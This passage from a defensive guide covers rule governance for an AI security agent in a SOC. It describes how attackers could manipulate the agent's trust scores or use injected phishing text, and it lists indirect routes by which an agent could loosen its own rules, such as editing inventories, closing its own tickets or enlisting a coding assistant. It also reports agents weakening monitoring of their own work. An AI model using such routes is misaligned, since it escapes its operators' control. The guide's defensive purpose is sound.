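Addington recommends a four-part workflow for changing rules: propose a specific difference based on the incident, have a colleague review and approve it, replay past cases, and handle emergencies separately. The proposed difference might be one line, marked here with a plus sign:

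```
Rule 17, version 42 to version 43
Applies to:   isolate_host, when the target is an office laptop

  Five laptops already isolated this hour:       escalate
+ Laptop's user has an open change ticket:       escalate
  Anything else:                                 allow
```

The reviewer should look for cases the line leaves out. This one doesn't cover a failure of the ticket system. By the earlier cost estimates, acting is the better choice for a laptop at night, so the reviewer asks for another line stating that the agent should act in that case.

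The team then replays the past six months of isolation requests. If there are 300 and each check takes 54 ms, as in Agent-Lock's tests, the replay takes about 16 seconds. It needs no language model, because the requests already exist. In this invented case, version 43 would have escalated 24 isolations that version 42 allowed. Only three involved someone in the middle of a change. The other 21 would have been escalated because people had forgotten to close their tickets. Five of those 21 laptops were infected, and the new rule would have left them connected until somebody answered the escalation.

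The team changes the condition to require a ticket whose scheduled period includes the current time. In a second replay, the rule escalates only the three isolations that happened during a change. Two were false alarms like the engineer's, and the third involved an infected laptop. Even in the third case, a person should probably make the decision. The team approves the revised rule and adds the incident to its permanent tests so that nobody later removes the line because it looks unnecessary.

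A change like this takes several hours of skilled work. Addington has not measured how much work it takes to maintain Agent-Lock's rules, and lists the number of rules, the frequency of updates and the time needed to fix a rule as things to measure next. As a rough guess, two changes a week at four hours each, plus 15 minutes a year to review each of 200 rules, come to about nine hours a week, or a quarter of one person's job. A SOC that records the time spent on each change can replace this guess with its own figures after a few months.

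### Releasing to a few machines first

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty content update (new data for its detection software) to its Windows customers all at once. The update disrupted airlines, banks and retailers around the world, according to Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*. CrowdStrike emphasised that the cause was a technical fault, not an attack.

A staged release limits this kind of damage. If a faulty update disables every computer that receives it, a company with 10,000 computers can limit the loss to 100 by sending the update to 1% of them first. The other 9,900 wait longer for protection, so a team may want to shorten the stages during an attack. It shouldn't skip them, because people have had the least time to test an urgent update.

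Most SOCs have only one policy engine, so they have to stage a release by target. For the first week, version 43 could run alongside version 42 without controlling anything, while the team reviews every request for which the two versions give different results. Version 43 could then control requests that affect laptops in the IT department, and later all office laptops. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed their system to allow a similar trial for the trained model that chooses the steps of an investigation. The model runs as a separate service, so engineers can test a new version beside the current one and return to an old version by changing a single setting.

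Staging works well for catching faults that affect nearly every request, such as a rule that crashes the engine, but it is nearly useless for checking a rare condition. The engineer's rule would have applied three times in six months, so a one-week trial has only about an 11% chance of including even one relevant case. The engineer therefore has to use the replay to test the condition.

Rolling back to version 42 doesn't reconnect isolated laptops, and it restores the permission that took the warehouse offline. If version 43 fails, the team should return to version 42 but temporarily escalate any isolation of a network engineer's laptop. The engine should also discard any decisions it stored under version 43.

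The SOC should ask its suppliers the same questions about staging, because the vendor of the policy engine, the EDR or the agent may be able to change the software overnight. If the SOC can delay updates by a day, it has some protection against another faulty release. If it keeps a backup policy engine, it should update the backup last, so that one bad version can't stop both.

### Emergency rules and their expiry dates

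Some changes can't wait for a staged release. If analysts discover at 03:00 that text in phishing emails is making the agent disable staff accounts, the analyst on duty should be able to change that action from "allow" to "escalate" within a minute, without approval. If a worm is spreading and the agent has reached its cap of five laptops an hour, raising the cap to 50 is also urgent, but a second person should approve it.

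The two cases differ because people soon complain about a rule that is too strict, but may not notice for months that a rule is too loose. Default deny is safer than default allow for the same reason.

| Change | Who approves | Checks before release | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency tightening | Analyst on duty | The rule is valid and the engine still answers | Review within 24 hours |
| Emergency loosening | Analyst and head of the SOC | Quick replay; permanent prohibitions stay in place | 4 hours |
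| Ordinary tightening | A reviewer who didn't write it | Tests, replay, staged release | None, but a yearly review |
| Ordinary loosening | Reviewer and owner of the affected systems | The same, with a longer trial alongside the old version | A fixed review date |

People often misjudge whether an edit tightens or loosens the rules, so a solver should classify each edit where the rule language allows it. An edit that tightens one permission and loosens another counts as a loosening.

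An emergency restriction should normally escalate the agent's actions to a person, who can still approve containment, instead of blocking them. An intruder could try to frighten a SOC into restricting its agent just before an attack, which is a good reason to tell the head of the SOC about every emergency change immediately.

Addington proposes giving every emergency rule an expiry time and a later review. Zeltser points out that security teams already set expiry dates for exceptions to policy, and his matrix also sets one for each grant of authority. A team that adds two temporary permissions a week will have 104 after a year if none expire, but about nine in force at any time if each lasts 30 days.

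An expiry date has the opposite effect on an emergency restriction. When the restriction lapses, the agent regains its authority, even if the phishing campaign is still going on. The 24 hours in the table should therefore be a deadline for a person to decide whether to lift the restriction. Until someone decides, the restriction should stay in force and the reminders should continue.

### Trust scores that adjust themselves

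Agent-Lock changes one part of its rules without any of these steps: the trust scores that it compares with a threshold before allowing a disruptive action. After each action it carries out, it updates the scores of the evidence used:

**After a good outcome: new trust = (1 − η) × old trust + η**

**After a bad outcome: new trust = (1 − η) × old trust**

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust changes. A fixed score becomes too high if the source deteriorates, for example because a log collector becomes misconfigured or an intruder takes it over.

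Addington publishes no value for η or for the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the speed of adjustment would be:

| η | Good outcomes to rise from 0.5 past 0.8 | Bad outcomes to fall from 0.95 below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Addington proves that these updates can never let the agent disrupt a Tier 0 machine, because the prohibition on doing so doesn't depend on trust. Addington also proves that, for less critical machines, a bad outcome can only reduce the set of actions that the engine allows. The proof doesn't limit the effect of a good outcome, which can enlarge that set. With η at 0.1, nine good outcomes would let the agent isolate a Tier 1 server on evidence that the engine had previously rejected, without anyone having reviewed the change.

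An attacker might be able to produce those nine outcomes, because the sample code checks the trust of only the first item of evidence the agent cites, but the trust update applies to every item used. Suppose the attacker sends nine crude attacks, each with an incriminating browser name. The agent blocks each one, citing an EDR alert first and the browser name second. Every block is correct, so trust in browser names rises from 0.5 to 0.81. The attacker can then write a browser name that incriminates a business partner's address, and the agent may block that address based on the browser name alone.

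The scores also depend on who judges the outcomes. On average, a source's trust settles at the share of its outcomes that people label as good. If a source is right 60% of the time and reviewers miss half of its mistakes, its trust will settle around 0.8. That miss rate is realistic, since analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted about half of the false "malicious" verdicts.

An attacker could also lower a source's trust score. At η = 0.1, two bad outcomes would take it from 0.95 to below the threshold, so provoking two false alarms from the EDR could stop the agent from using the EDR as evidence for containment. The score might then stay low, because Agent-Lock updates trust only after carrying out an action. A source below the threshold can recover only if it supports actions that don't require high trust or appears alongside better evidence.

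A SOC can keep most of the benefit by treating decreases and increases in score differently. The engine could lower scores automatically, but escalate rather than block when a source falls below the threshold. Any increase past the threshold would go through the ordinary procedure for loosening a rule. Scores for fields that outsiders can write, such as browser names and email subjects, should be permanently capped below the threshold, however often their contents turn out to be accurate.

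### Who may change the rules

The agent must never be able to change its own rules. If it could, every other limit would hold only as long as the agent left it alone and nobody hijacked the agent. Write access to the engine's code or the asset records would also violate the assumptions behind Addington's Tier 0 guarantee.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work after treating routine instructions as permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges and denying them write access to logs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

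Removing the agent's access to the rule files is only the start. An agent can also loosen its rules indirectly if it can:

- edit the asset inventory or the change calendar
- close its own tickets as "correctly contained", which would raise trust scores
- use an account that releases new versions of the rules
- ask another agent, such as a programmer's coding assistant, to edit the files

The last route is easy to overlook because a different team usually runs the coding assistant. A release system blocks this route if it accepts only versions with two recorded human approvals and no agent can create an approval record.

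An agent may still suggest changes. Addington plans to have language models propose rules based on past incidents, with people reviewing and committing them. Reviewers should remember that attackers' actions helped shape the incident history. Someone who triggers fifty harmless alerts from one address could lead a model to suggest ignoring that address. Along with the model's explanation, reviewers should see the incidents behind the suggestion and a solver's list of what the change would newly allow the agent to do.

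Whoever writes a rule change shouldn't be the only person who approves it, and the owner of a production server should have a say before the agent gets authority over it. The SOC should log rule changes where its own administrators can't edit the log. Otherwise, an attacker with one stolen administrator account could loosen a rule and hide the change.

### When to suspend the agent's authority

Fixing a rule takes hours or days, and the agent may repeat its mistake in the meantime. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices, some of which deal with this period. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. In a press release, NSA (2026) urged every organisation using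 such agents, and network defenders in particular, to adopt the practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the isolated environments used for model tests.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, a SOC should record a near-miss if the policy engine wrongly allows the agent to isolate a domain controller on its own initiative and only the EDR's permissions stop it.

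A SOC needs a wider definition than the agencies' when deciding whether to suspend an agent. The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because those actions follow an attacker's instructions. That makes sense for studying how agents misbehave by themselves, but during an incident nobody knows whether an agent is disabling accounts because of an injected email or its own error, and the accounts need protection either way. The definition also seems to leave out an agent that follows every rule but isolates the payroll server because of an outdated record.

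The agencies recommend preparing a control policy that sets out responses to specific scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. They also advise organisations to establish criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Each SOC therefore has to write its own scale, perhaps like this one:

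| Event | Authority to suspend | Condition for restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to change its rules, logs or permissions | Everything except reading | The team explains the attempt and closes the route |
| The agent carries out a forbidden action | That action, on every target | The corrected rule passes new tests |
| Injected text changes a containment decision | Containment without approval | The agent resists new wordings in tests |
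| The change calendar stops updating | Actions whose rules need it | The calendar is current again |
| The vendor changes the model | Containment without approval | The new version passes the acceptance tests |
| Six wrongful laptop isolations in a day | Laptop isolation without approval | The team finds the cause, or confirms it was chance |

The policy engine can detect some of these events itself and suspend the authority immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of automatic restriction when an agent behaves unexpectedly. A person should always decide when to restore the authority, because whatever caused the problem may also have affected the data an automatic check would use.

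Suspending too much is also a mistake. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations which can't determine the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Good logs help prevent this. If they show the SOC within ten minutes that a fault affected only requests to disable accounts, the agent can keep isolating laptops. Without those logs, the only safe choice is to stop everything, and during an attack that could be very harmful.

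One practice in the document's recovery stage is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. The UK's AI Security Institute did this after its agents acted against real people and organisations during a test in July. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations and their environments. It resumed most of its evaluation activity about two months after the incident, with the first phase of work complete.

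A SOC should likewise restore an agent's authority on the basis of completed changes and new test results, not because a fortnight has passed without a serious error. An agent that causes one serious error every two months would get through most fortnights without one. The SOC can begin by restoring authority over the IT department's laptops, as it did the first time.
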